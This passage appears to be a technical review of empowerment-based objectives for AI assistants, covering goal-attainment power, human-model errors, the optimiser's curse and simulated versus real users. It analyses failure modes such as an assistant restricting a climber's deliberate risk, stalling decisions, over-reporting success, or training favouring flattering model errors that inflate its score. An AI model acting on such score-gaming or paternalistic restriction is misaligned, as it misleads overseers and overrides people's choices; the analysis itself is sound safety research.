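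The incentive may not need the worst-case assumption. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person faces two unlabelled buttons and an assistant that could do either of two tasks. The person presses at random whether they expect the worst response or an average one, so the assistant gains as much from labelling the buttons in either case. In their 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result about commitments from the milder assumption that the person gives some probability to every action the assistant has not ruled out. The worst-case assumption therefore looks more like a flaw than a strength, because it distorts the score and the incentive exists without it in both the example and the 2026 result.

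### Asking again, and withholding dangerous things

Modeling a person as fallible changes how many options an assistant offers and gives it a reason to check instructions. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B, but has a 10% chance of naming the wrong one each time they state their choice. The assistant acts only after the person has named the same option k times in a row. If the answers conflict, they start again. Asking more questions filters out more mistakes, but it takes longer and gives the person more chances to make a slip that restarts the process.

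The 2025 version values each arrangement at

p / (1 − γᵏ q)

Here p is the chance that all k answers are right, q is the chance that they conflict, and γ is the person's discount factor, set to 0.99. The 2026 version multiplies the result by γᵏ because the first round of questions also takes time. The table gives the results, which are the person's discounted chances of getting what they want.

| Times the assistant asks back | 2025 version | 2026 version |
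|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The assistant would ask back twice under the 2025 formula and once under the 2026 formula. The best two values in each column are so close that the exact number means little, but both formulas clearly favour asking at least once. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask, because its score doesn't account for human mistakes.

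These figures assume that the person's mistakes are independent. Someone who has misread the options will give the same wrong answer every time, and further questions will only delay them. The figures also assume that the assistant's objective counts only the person's present power. If it counts their future power too, the assistant will ask more often, because the person keeps the choice until the assistant acts. It would then ask some questions to postpone the decision, whether or not they were likely to catch a mistake.

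Another example concerns a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Without the pill, the person can reach 100 goals. Owning it adds at most one more, and in a coma the only goal they can reach is staying alive. With the example's settings, the assistant values each step at minus one divided by the number of reachable goals. Handing over the pill improves this value from −1/100 to about −1/101, a gain of roughly one ten-thousandth per step. A coma would reduce it to −1, a loss of almost 1 per step over the roughly 100 steps the assistant looks ahead. The assistant will therefore hand over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million at each step.

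The limit is looser for more useful things. By the same formula, an assistant would hand over something that doubled the person's 100 goals if the risk of an equally bad outcome was below about one in 20,000 per step. But nobody could measure risks this small by watching one person, so in practice the decision would depend on what the human model assumed. The calculation also uses only the probability that the person takes the pill, so it treats someone who might swallow it by mistake the same as someone who has thought about it for years.

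In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham discuss harm without analyzing it formally. They expect that an assistant would be even less willing to provide the means to harm other people, because the objective gives so much weight to those who lose power.

### The key and the door

The 2025 version includes one learning experiment, in a small gridworld. A simulated person wants to reach a green square but cannot open the locked door in the way. The assistant is given no information about the green square and treats every open square as a possible goal. In the first phase of training, the program learns by trial and error how the person would walk to each square, with a small extra reward for getting closer. In the second, the assistant learns to raise the score calculated from that behaviour.

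Heitzig and Potham repeated the training five times with different random seeds. In all five runs, the assistant fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so that the person could pass. No one had rewarded it for any of these steps. The steps raised the score because they let the person reach squares that had been out of reach.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can work, but it is weak evidence that an explicit human model helps. Heitzig and Potham did not compare their assistant with one that maximised empowerment or effective empowerment. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained an assistant simply to increase another agent's choices, and it also learned to open a door and move aside. Heitzig and Potham's human model was also as good as it could be, because the assistant was helping the same simulated person whose behaviour the program had learned.

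### Deriving the score from axioms

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham rebuilt the theory on axioms, conditions they think any good measure of power should meet. Several of these determine the formula for a single person. Goals should count equally whatever their names, the ranking of two situations should not depend on a goal that is equally attainable in both, and unreachable goals should add nothing. Together, these conditions mean the score must be built from a sum with one term for each goal. A preference for reliability makes each term grow faster than the probability of reaching its goal. Delaying every goal equally should not change which situation ranks higher, so each term must be a power of that probability, with an exponent above one. The logarithm comes from requiring that power over two unrelated games add up.

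A debatable consequence of the reliability axiom is that the assistant gains more by improving something the person already does well than by giving the same amount of help with something they find hard. With ζ at 2, raising someone's chance of reaching a goal from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the sum, over three times the 0.05 added by raising it from 20% to 30%. Between people, the objective tends the other way and favours whoever has less power.

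The sum also depends on how finely the list of goals divides the world. A person who can go to either a garden or a library has 1 bit. If the list counts ten spots in the garden as separate goals, the same person has 3.46 bits, and the assistant will put far more effort into keeping the garden open than the library. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion. They suggest treating each state in the assistant's model of the world as a goal, although the result then depends on how finely that model divides the world. They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the assistant learns. They describe this as a middle ground between their approach and goal inference.

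None of the axioms determines the human model. The proofs take a goal-conditioned policy as given, and the 2025 model of a fallible person now appears only as an example in an appendix, without the worst-case assumption. A designer could replace it with a perfect reasoner, and the score would still satisfy the axioms. The axioms support the formula that turns probabilities into power, but the accuracy of those probabilities depends on the policy that produces them.

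Heitzig and Potham promise a companion paper with experimental tests and methods for larger problems. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the key-and-door gridworld remains the main experiment on their approach.

### Why guarantees start from goals

The strongest theoretical argument for measuring goals came in November 2026 from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a group that includes Heitzig. They prove a chain of inequalities:

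floor from goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actions ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is how much an observer who sees everything that happens would learn about the person's goal. It cannot exceed the information that the person's actions carry about what follows, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Empowerment is the maximum of that information over all possible behaviour, including the person's own, so it is at least as large.

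The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that people wanted whatever they got. If people usually reach their goals, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information. Suppose two goals are equally likely and the person reaches the one they want 90% of the time, with every failure looking the same. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, and the floor is about 0.53 bits. The floor holds only if no course of events satisfies two goals at once. It rises with goal-attainment power, so an assistant that increases this power also raises a guaranteed minimum for every other quantity in the chain.

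The chain provides no guarantee in the other direction. In one counterexample, an assistant can give a person either the means to reach any of four goals or a board of seven switches that don't help with any of them. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each of three steps. This gives them eight options per step and 9 bits of empowerment, but they cannot reach any goal. With the other option, they can reach each of the four goals with certainty, but their empowerment is only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, and adding more switches would widen the gap without limit.

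Rewiring the controls changes neither goal revelation nor either kind of empowerment. If someone swaps the two outcomes in the 90% example and the person carries on as before, an observer who knows about the swap can still tell which goal the person was pursuing. Goal revelation therefore stays at 0.9 bits, while the floor falls to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that positive guarantees come only from the goal-attainment end of the chain.

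This is consistent with Myers and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees people a minimum average reward based on their effective empowerment. The theorem assumes that every state stays within reach and that people tend to choose the actions that are really better for them. The board of switches violates the first assumption, and a person who trusts swapped controls violates the second. The disagreement is about how often real situations resemble these counterexamples.

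Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments without useless switches or swapped outcomes. Each had 50 states, and a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. The order of the chain held in all 50,000 states, with averages of 0.585 bits for empowerment, 0.497 for goal revelation and 0.274 for the floor. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 58% of the environments, as did goal revelation and the floor in 42%. When the measures differed, the difference was usually small, since the state with the highest floor ranked on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. The measures therefore often point to similar states in ordinary conditions, and the case for goal-attainment power depends mostly on the danger of unusual conditions.

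Its guarantee also depends on the human model. To calculate goal-attainment power, an assistant has to predict how a person would pursue goals that they may never have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that their bounds therefore apply to the modelled person, and extend to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. With the swapped controls, the score falls to zero reachable goals only if the human model includes the person's false belief about the controls. If the model represents the person as knowing about the swap, the score stays as high as before, even though the real person fails every time.

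Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective on its own. The LessWrong post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends trying formal measures of power but warns that they may not be suitable targets for an AI to optimise.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, a kind of wishful thinking. In 2025 they were particularly concerned about the numbers that describe the strength and content of people's habits, their rationality and their beliefs about one another. At the panel, changing the assumed β from 2 to 4 raises the score from 1.02 to 1.85 bits without making the person any less likely to press the wrong button. If the process that trains the assistant's model also rewards high scores, it may favour an error of this kind over real help, because the error is easier to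 produce. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham extend the warning to the list of possible goals and the level of detail in the model. They also call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach, including the parts that supply the human model.

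## The case that modelling the person is the main difficulty

The methods covered so far all assume that someone has already identified and described the person. Myers and colleagues assume that something in the environment counts as the human's actions, and Heitzig and Potham's proofs take a goal-conditioned policy as given. Sceptics think these assumptions leave out most of the difficulty. They argue that before an assistant can measure a person's power, it has to know where the person ends and the rest of the world begins, which of their choices are mistakes, and what they could do but have never done, and that watching the person is not enough to determine any of these.

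### Where the person ends

Suppose a visitor opens the four doors with a phone app, and the app opens doors at random when the visitor isn't using it. If the assistant treats the phone as part of the visitor, the app's commands are the visitor's actions and carry 2 bits of information about which door opens. If it treats the phone as part of the building, only the visitor's taps count, and a visitor who never taps has an effective empowerment of zero. The formula for mutual information works either way, because whoever applies it chooses what counts as an action.

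Groups raise the same problem. If a couple shares a bank account and each partner decides between two uses for half of the money, each has 1 bit of empowerment and the household has 2. If one partner takes over both decisions, that partner has 2 bits and the other has none, but the household still has 2. An assistant that treated the household as a single agent would not detect the second partner's loss. Cannell accepts in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that agency is fluid and comes in layers. The two halves of a brain normally act as one agent but can act as separate agents in split-brain patients, and companies are agents too.

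One critic of Cannell's proposal objected that an AI could predict the world well without using the ordinary concept of a person. It might represent people as systems that regulate their oxygen and water, as collections of competing drives, as parts of a growing society, or as agents that include their clothes and phones. Each description implies a different set of actions, and so a different measure of empowerment. An AI that had learned the wrong description could empower something that nobody had in mind.

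Cannell replied that the AI would resemble a brain, and that brains do not understand other people through theories like these. Empathy existed long before anyone had the concept of a self-regulating system. A mind that can model itself can use that model as a template for others. The critic answered that evolution fitted this ability to our ancestors' needs, so an AI trained in a different setting might learn different concepts. But the critic came to think that the concept of empowering an agent is robust enough for an AI to find, and stopped regarding this as the main worry.

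Cannell's reply is convincing for the stranger descriptions, especially for an AI trained on human writing, which often refers to people in the ordinary sense. It doesn't help with the phone or the household, because people disagree about such cases. A designer can often settle the matter by choosing a definition, such as counting whatever a person types to a coding assistant as that person's actions. This gets harder when an AI manages the affairs of a family or a company. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over who counts as human in very large settings. They also mention that a designer could measure the collective power of every possible group, which would avoid choosing between the couple and the two partners. But 30 people form more than a billion groups, and the designer would still have to define where each individual ends.

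### Stair gates and mountains

People often accept limits on their options for the sake of safety. They put gates at the top of stairs, restrict the sale of addictive drugs and design electrical sockets to hide live wires. Someone who never made mistakes would gain nothing from these measures and would lose a little freedom. An assistant would therefore count them as empowering only if its model of the person included human error. Another of Cannell's critics argued that specifying this error is an ill-posed problem and contains most of the difficulty of aligning an AI with human values. The designer would have to specify that the AI should empower people as they actually reason, rather than idealized versions of them.

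Cannell replied that no model of human irrationality is necessary, because death, disability and addiction are severe losses of power, and an AI that looks far enough ahead will guard against them. Cannell also argued that the AI should calculate a child's power using its own understanding of stairs, which is better than the child's, and so put up a safety gate.

A simple calculation shows how far this reply works. Suppose a child can get to eight places in a house, which is 3 bits, and a gate would reduce them to four, or 2 bits. Without the gate, there is a probability q each day of a fall that permanently reduces the child's power to zero. The assistant adds up the bits for each day and discounts each further day by a factor γ. The expected totals are

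without the gate: 3 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

with the gate: 2 / (1 − γ)

The gate gives the higher total when q is greater than (1 − γ) / 2γ. If the assistant looks about ten days ahead (γ = 0.9), it will install the gate only if the daily risk is above one in 18. If it looks about 1,000 days ahead (γ = 0.999), a risk of about one in 2,000 is enough. Cannell is therefore right that a longer horizon favours protection. But if the assistant assumes that the child will always use the stairs safely, q is zero and the gate is never worthwhile, however far ahead the assistant looks. Channel capacity builds in this assumption, because it scores a state by the best use anyone could make of it.

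So the assistant's better understanding has to include a prediction of what the child will do, which is a human model, but one much easier to build than the critic suggested. The assistant needs only an accident rate, which it could take from records of other children. It doesn't need a theory of rationality, because a fall is a disaster for the child whatever caused it.

Adults who take risks on purpose are harder to deal with. Suppose a mountain doubles the number of places a climber can go, from four to eight, and carries a one-in-1,000 risk of death each day. An assistant that looks 1,000 days ahead would close the mountain because, as with the stairs, the risk of death outweighs the added options. The calculation does not include whether the climber understands and accepts the danger. Looking further ahead makes this worse. Cannell's essay invites readers to imagine what they might become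 in a thousand years, and over that horizon the acceptable risk falls to about one in 730,000 per day.

Cannell's answer to cases like this is that people who give up one kind of power often gain another. A trip in a deep-sea submarine costs money, but the passenger comes back with knowledge and a good story to tell. This may also be true of many climbers, but to count the story as a gain, the assistant has to model their friends and predict how they will react to it. If the friends are unimpressed, the assistant still has no reason to respect the climber's decision. It has to be able to distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices in order to stop the child but let the climber go.

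### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Behaviour alone cannot supply that distinction, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. All of the person's skill, bias and carelessness belongs to the planner. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, and a planner and a reward function explain it if

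p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function. The table applies this to someone who always presses the first of the four buttons, and adds the goal-attainment power that each explanation implies.

| What the person wants | How they choose | Goal-attainment power |
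|---|---|---|
| To reach the first room | They press the best button for what they want | 2 bits |
| Anything at all | They press the first button whatever they want | 0 bits |
| To avoid the first room | They press the worst button for what they want | Minus infinity, because they never reach a room they want |

More observation would not refute the last explanation, even though it sounds absurd. Suppose someone rewired the panel and the person switched to whichever button now opened the first room. A perfectly perverse chooser who hated that room would do the same. The theorem holds even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

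Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less contrived example, in which Alice is playing poker and holds a full house that only one pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two explanations give her opposite goals but predict the same move. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's thought process could settle the question, if the observer knew what each step in it meant. In practice, people would watch how she played when she knew Bob's cards, but they would rely on many assumptions about human beings to interpret what they saw.

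Preferring the simplest explanation may not identify what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since its program only has to reverse two signs. The explanation in which the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do is close to the simplest possible, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic explanation must also describe human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic explanation longer, though they do not prove it.

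They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" (beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour) and cannot deduce them from behaviour alone. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

### From preferences to abilities

The theorem is about what people want, and empowerment was supposed to make that question unnecessary. Two of the measures, empowerment and effective empowerment, do avoid it. They have the same value under all three explanations because neither depends on the reason for the press. The theorem also provides an argument for such measures. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person, and an assistant that values the person's own influence has less reason to do so.

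The problem fully affects goal-attainment power, as the table shows. A goal-conditioned policy is a planner that takes any goal and returns the behaviour that would follow. An observer sees the behaviour that follows from the person's actual goal, without knowing what that goal is. Calculating the score also requires the behaviour that would follow from every other goal, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that records of behaviour cannot provide.

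The problem remains even if the assistant rules out perverse explanations and assumes the softmax rule. Under that rule, behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value between the options. Someone who chooses the garden over the library 88% of the time may want it badly and choose carelessly (a difference of 1 and a β of 2), or prefer it mildly and choose carefully (a difference of 0.5 and a β of 4). This ambiguity matters when an observer wants to know how capable the person is, rather than only which option they prefer. At the panel, these two values of β gave scores 0.83 bits apart. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant might estimate β from observations, and cite a study that classified people's mental workload from brain recordings. Such a recording could show that someone is overloaded, but not which of their choices they would take back.

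The most practical form of the problem is working out why a person never uses an option. Suppose a visitor uses three of four buttons equally often and never presses the other one. They may not want what is behind its door, may not have noticed the button, or may be unable to reach it.

| Why the visitor never presses the button | Effective empowerment | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power | What would help |
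|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't want to enter the room | 1.58 | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| They haven't noticed the button | 1.58 | 2 | 1.58 | Pointing it out |
| They can't reach the button | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Lowering the panel |

The record of presses is the same in each case, so effective empowerment, which an assistant calculates from that record, is also the same. The other two measures differ only because someone has already told the assistant which case it is dealing with. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about economists who infer preferences from choices: failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that the person wanted to fail.

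Even if a person is perfectly rational, their behaviour may not reveal their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about which goal someone has. In their random environments, where the simulated person always chose the best action, at least two of the five goals had the same best action in 33% of states. On average, this overlap accounted for only 0.14 bits of what an observer failed to learn about the goal, compared with 1.69 bits from chance in the outcomes. In ordinary conditions, chance may therefore hide more about a person's goal than shared behaviour does.

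Still, ability is easier to test than preference. The assistant can ask the visitor to go to the room they never enter. If they manage it, the button was within reach. If they fail, they may not have tried, so the assistant has to assume that people who agree to do something usually try. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a far weaker one than a theory of human values. The sceptics' claim that modelling a person contains most of the alignment problem therefore looks too strong when the question is only what someone can do.

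Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer another partial answer, a statistic that a company could calculate from records of how people use its system. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, P, with how often they would achieve a goal by chance, C:

P log₂(P / C) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − C))

The result is a minimum for goal revelation. If visitors reach the room they want 90% of the time and each visit ends in one of the four rooms, P is 0.9, C is 0.25 and the minimum is 1.37 bits. If they succeed only a quarter of the time, the minimum is zero. The company needs to know which goal each person was pursuing, but not how people would pursue goals they don't have. The statistic also leaves out abandoned goals, so a visitor who gave up on a room years ago, after failing to reach the button, no longer counts as a failure.

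### What statistics and language models can supply

One objection is that general statistics about people are enough, so the assistant doesn't need a detailed model of each person. Heitzig and Potham rely on this assumption when they take the list of possible goals from language models. The assumption seems right for goals, because the list only has to include whatever the person might pursue.

General statistics are less useful for abilities. Suppose 90% of visitors can reach all four buttons, and the rest can reach only three. An assistant that assumed every visitor had a 90% chance of using the fourth button would assign each of them 1.93 bits of goal-attainment power. The visitors who cannot reach it have only 1.58 bits, and they are the ones who need the panel lowered.

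Another reply is that language models already contain good models of human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham say that systems built on them understand social norms, and use this to support their assumptions about what people expect of one another. A stronger version of the argument is that a model trained on human writing can also absorb the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour, because people write constantly about slips, addictions, reckless decisions and brave ones. Writing is behaviour too, so the theorem still allows a world in which everyone means the opposite of what they write, though few people would worry about that possibility. This is the best available answer to the theorem, but it doesn't yield a single standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different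 ways, and in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

Predicting behaviour well is not enough. A language model that predicts that the visitor will never press the third button is right whether they dislike the room, haven't seen the button or can't reach it. The assistant has to draw on what the model has learned about people's reasons and circumstances, for example that a visitor in a wheelchair may be unable to reach a high button. The same knowledge could help the assistant install the stair gate but leave the mountain open. However, it would then rely on learned human judgements about which risks are worth taking, whereas Cannell argued for empowerment on the grounds that a safe AI could do without a detailed model of human values.

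## How errors about a person's abilities change what the assistant does

An assistant that treats people as fallible has to estimate how fallible they are, and it will sometimes be wrong. Heitzig and Potham describe a simple case that shows the effect of such errors. The assistant decides how many options to give someone, like a designer choosing how many buttons to put on a panel. More options let the person pursue more goals, but also give them more ways to pick the wrong option.

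### How many options to offer

Suppose each of k options serves a different goal. The person values the option that serves their own goal at 1 and the others at 0, and chooses by the softmax rule. They pick the right option with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

This chance is the same whichever goal they have, so with ζ at 2 their goal-attainment power is

power = log₂(k × p²)

Adding options raises k but lowers p. Since e^β stays fixed, power is highest where ln k − 2 ln(e^β + k − 1) is highest. The slope of that expression is zero when

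1/k = 2 / (e^β + k − 1)

which gives k = e^β − 1.

If β is 2, e^β is 7.39 and the best whole number of options is 6. The person then picks the right one 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. That success rate is low for an ideal menu and would be alarming for a choice between medicines. It depends on ζ, which sets how strongly the score rewards reliability. In general, the best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). Raising ζ from 2 to 3 would cut the menu to about three options, and the person would choose correctly 79% of the time.

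The table shows what happens when the assistant is right or wrong about β, with ζ at 2 and power in bits.

| Assumed β | Actual β | Options offered | Power the assistant expects | Power the person has | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 2 | 19 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The overrated person, in the second row, has 19 options and picks the right one only 29% of the time. They get 0.69 bits, barely more than the 0.63 they would get from a menu of two. The assistant falsely reports success because it records 2.40 bits, more than twice what any menu could give this person. The underrated person, in the third row, chooses correctly 80% of the time, but the assistant leaves 13 of the goals they could have pursued off the menu.

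The person loses about the same amount from either error, 0.41 bits in one case and 0.46 in the other, and the losses would be equal if the assistant could offer fractions of an option. Overrating the person's abilities is the more dangerous error because it doesn't show up in the assistant's own score.

Even a small error in β distorts the assistant's estimate of the person's power. If the assistant puts β at 2.2 when it is really 2, it will offer eight options. The person loses only 0.02 bits, because power changes very little near the best number of options, but the assistant will expect 1.34 bits when the person has 1.08. A large error can also greatly reduce the power itself. If the assistant puts β at 4, it will offer 54 options and expect 3.80 bits. The person will have −0.31 bits, which is less than if the assistant had given them a single option.

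Errors of this size are easy to make. Between two options, a person with β at 2 picks the right one 88% of the time, and a person with β at 3 does so 95% of the time. In a test of 20 such choices, the person with β at 3 would make one mistake on average, and the person with β at 2 would have a 29% chance of making at most one. An assistant relying on a short test could therefore confuse the two, even though one needs 6 options and the other 19.

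The form of the human model matters as much as its parameter value. Heitzig and Potham use a person who slips at a fixed rate in their example about asking for confirmation. Someone who slips 12% of the time, however long the menu, would have 3.88 bits with 19 options, and adding options would always increase that figure. With two options, this person behaves identically to the softmax chooser with β at 2, so a designer could tell them apart only by watching people use longer menus. Neither model is realistic, since real people scan, search and learn where things are, and six is not a recommended menu size.

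Scores that leave out β avoid errors in estimating it, but they also don't reflect the person's mistakes. If each button does what it should and the person's goals are equally common, both empowerment and effective empowerment are log₂ k with k options, because wrong presses vary as much as right ones. Both scores rise from 2.58 bits with 6 options to 4.25 with 19. An assistant that maximised either score would keep adding buttons, as it would if it assumed the person never made mistakes.

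### Why an optimiser finds its own overestimates

Overestimates and underestimates of a person's abilities don't cancel out over many decisions, because the assistant uses these estimates to choose what to do.

Suppose the assistant can present the options in ten formats, such as a list, a map or a spoken menu. The person's β is 2 in all of them. The assistant's estimate for each format is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, so its estimates are right on average. But there is a 98% chance that at least one estimate is 3, and the assistant will choose a format with that estimate because it expects that format to give the person the most power. It will then offer 19 options, expecting 2.40 bits but delivering 0.69. Estimates of 1 are just as common, but they do no harm here because the assistant passes over those formats.

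Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It gets worse as the assistant compares more alternatives. With two formats, the chance of acting on an overestimate is 56%. A more capable assistant that searches through more plans will therefore be more exposed to errors in its human model, unless that model also improves. Heitzig and Potham's warning about wishful thinking concerned a training process that might favour flattering errors, but the optimiser's curse can arise from unbiased errors without such a process.

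Heitzig and Potham's main protection is soft maximisation. The assistant chooses actions at random but is more likely to choose those with higher scores, and a parameter β_r sets how strongly it favours them. They keep β_r finite partly because errors in the model, or aspects of power that the score misses, will make some actions seem empowering when they aren't.

Suppose the assistant has estimated nine of the ten formats correctly but overrates the tenth, scoring it 3. If it considers only the person's immediate power and the formula's other parameters are 1, it chooses each format with a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of β_r times its score. With β_r at 5, the value from the key-and-door gridworld, it picks the overrated format 91% of the time. With β_r at 1, it does so 22% of the time, compared with 10% if it chose at random. These figures would be the same if the tenth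 format really were that good, so soft maximisation makes the assistant less likely to act on real advantages as well as mistaken ones.

Choosing softly also makes the assistant clumsy. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches and hands over the ones a person can use. If some switches would destroy the world, the robot will flip one of them with some probability, which is higher the softer its choices are. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it will be clumsy, so that it avoids dangerous boxes, and then act more precisely than it had planned. This would protect people from the robot's random mistakes, but not from its errors about those people.

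An assistant that is uncertain about the human model does better, at least when choosing the size of a menu. Suppose it thinks β is equally likely to be 2 or 3 and maximises the average score. The best number of options is then the square root of 6.39 × 19.09, or about 11. This menu gives a person with β = 2 a score of 0.99 bits and a person with β = 3 a score of 2.29 bits, each only about a tenth of a bit less than the best menu for that person would give. An assistant using Heitzig and Potham's objective, which penalises uncertainty, would offer nine options.

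But uncertainty protects people only against errors the assistant considers possible. If β were really 1, the menu of 11 would leave the person with −0.99 bits. Uncertainty about β would also fail to protect people who don't follow the softmax rule if the assistant were certain that they did.

The same approach can reduce the optimiser's curse. If the assistant knows that its estimates are noisy and that formats rarely differ much, it can attribute an estimate of 3 mostly to luck and move it back towards 2. This requires a second model, of how wrong the first one tends to be, which the assistant can get only by comparing its predictions with what real people do.

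### Evidence from reward inference

The closest theoretical evidence comes from work on inferring goals from behaviour, where researchers faced the problem of wrong human models earlier. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a human model has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They measured the model's error as its divergence from the person's behaviour.

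Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, as in steering, then for any human model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation but whose reward function is very different from the inferred one. The squared error can exceed half its largest possible value. They constructed such a person by changing the behaviour at precisely the recorded actions, and they think real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

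Their second result gives a guarantee under a stronger assumption:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The constant c is larger when behaviour more clearly identifies a single reward function. Roughly, the assumption is that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails. In gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, though, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, whether the biases were simulated or derived from real people's play.

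Only part of this carries over to empowerment. Reward inference works out goals from behaviour, while a goal-attainment score starts with a goal and predicts the person's behaviour, then their chance of success. The second approach is safer in one respect because, if the divergence between the model and the person is small for every goal and situation, the predicted chance of success for a single choice is wrong by at most the square root of half that divergence. The contrived failure in reward inference therefore has no equivalent for a single choice, though errors can build up over a long plan.

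The forward calculation is more demanding in another respect. Hong and colleagues' guarantee requires the model to be accurate only for the person's actual reward, in the situations they encounter. Calculating goal-attainment power also requires the model to be accurate for goals the person has never pursued.

Two earlier studies concern errors similar to ones an empowering assistant could make. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared the effect of people's biases with the effect of ignoring them. In randomly generated problems and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming a softmax chooser impaired inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward without seeing a more distant one. An observer who assumed this person was a softmax chooser would conclude that the distant reward could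 not be much better.

An empowering assistant would instead make the mistake of counting the distant reward as something the same person could reach, which would make the score too high. It might put its effort into keeping open a path that the person would never consider and that would benefit nobody.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a robot that is wrong about which options a person had. For example, a shopper might buy an expensive pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they wanted the expensive pack. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and learns the opposite of their real reward. An assistant that doesn't infer goals can't make that reversal, but it can still count the cheaper pack as an option the shopper had, and so not point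 it out. The study also found that some of these errors do much less harm than others, and suggests that designers could deliberately err in the safer direction. When an assistant estimates how many options a person has, the safer error is to underrate the person's abilities slightly, because the assistant will then tend to give them more options than it reports.

### Simulated users and real people

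A language model that plays a user is also a model of a human, and researchers have compared such models with real people since at least 2024. Two studies from 2026 used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. The customer has instructions to request something, such as a return or a flight change, and a program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer, but these studies also used people.

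*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models acting as users than with people. In a goal-attainment score with ζ = 2, replacing 63.6% with 77.8% for every goal would add 0.58 bits regardless of the number of goals, although the change would not help anyone.

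The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while people often began with a vague request. Only 1% of messages from the model GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. When something went wrong, simulated users more often tried another approach, while people complained. An assistant trained with such partners would have little reason to ask questions or recover from misunderstandings. In effect, it would overestimate people's abilities, as does the assistant that offers 19 options.

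Better language models may not solve this. Outside the GPT series, more capable models did not reliably behave more like people. Four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users or sound human didn't close the gap either. The agent did worse with them than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. When the researchers told another model how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. That test had only 50 tasks, so it doesn't rule out that better instructions would help.

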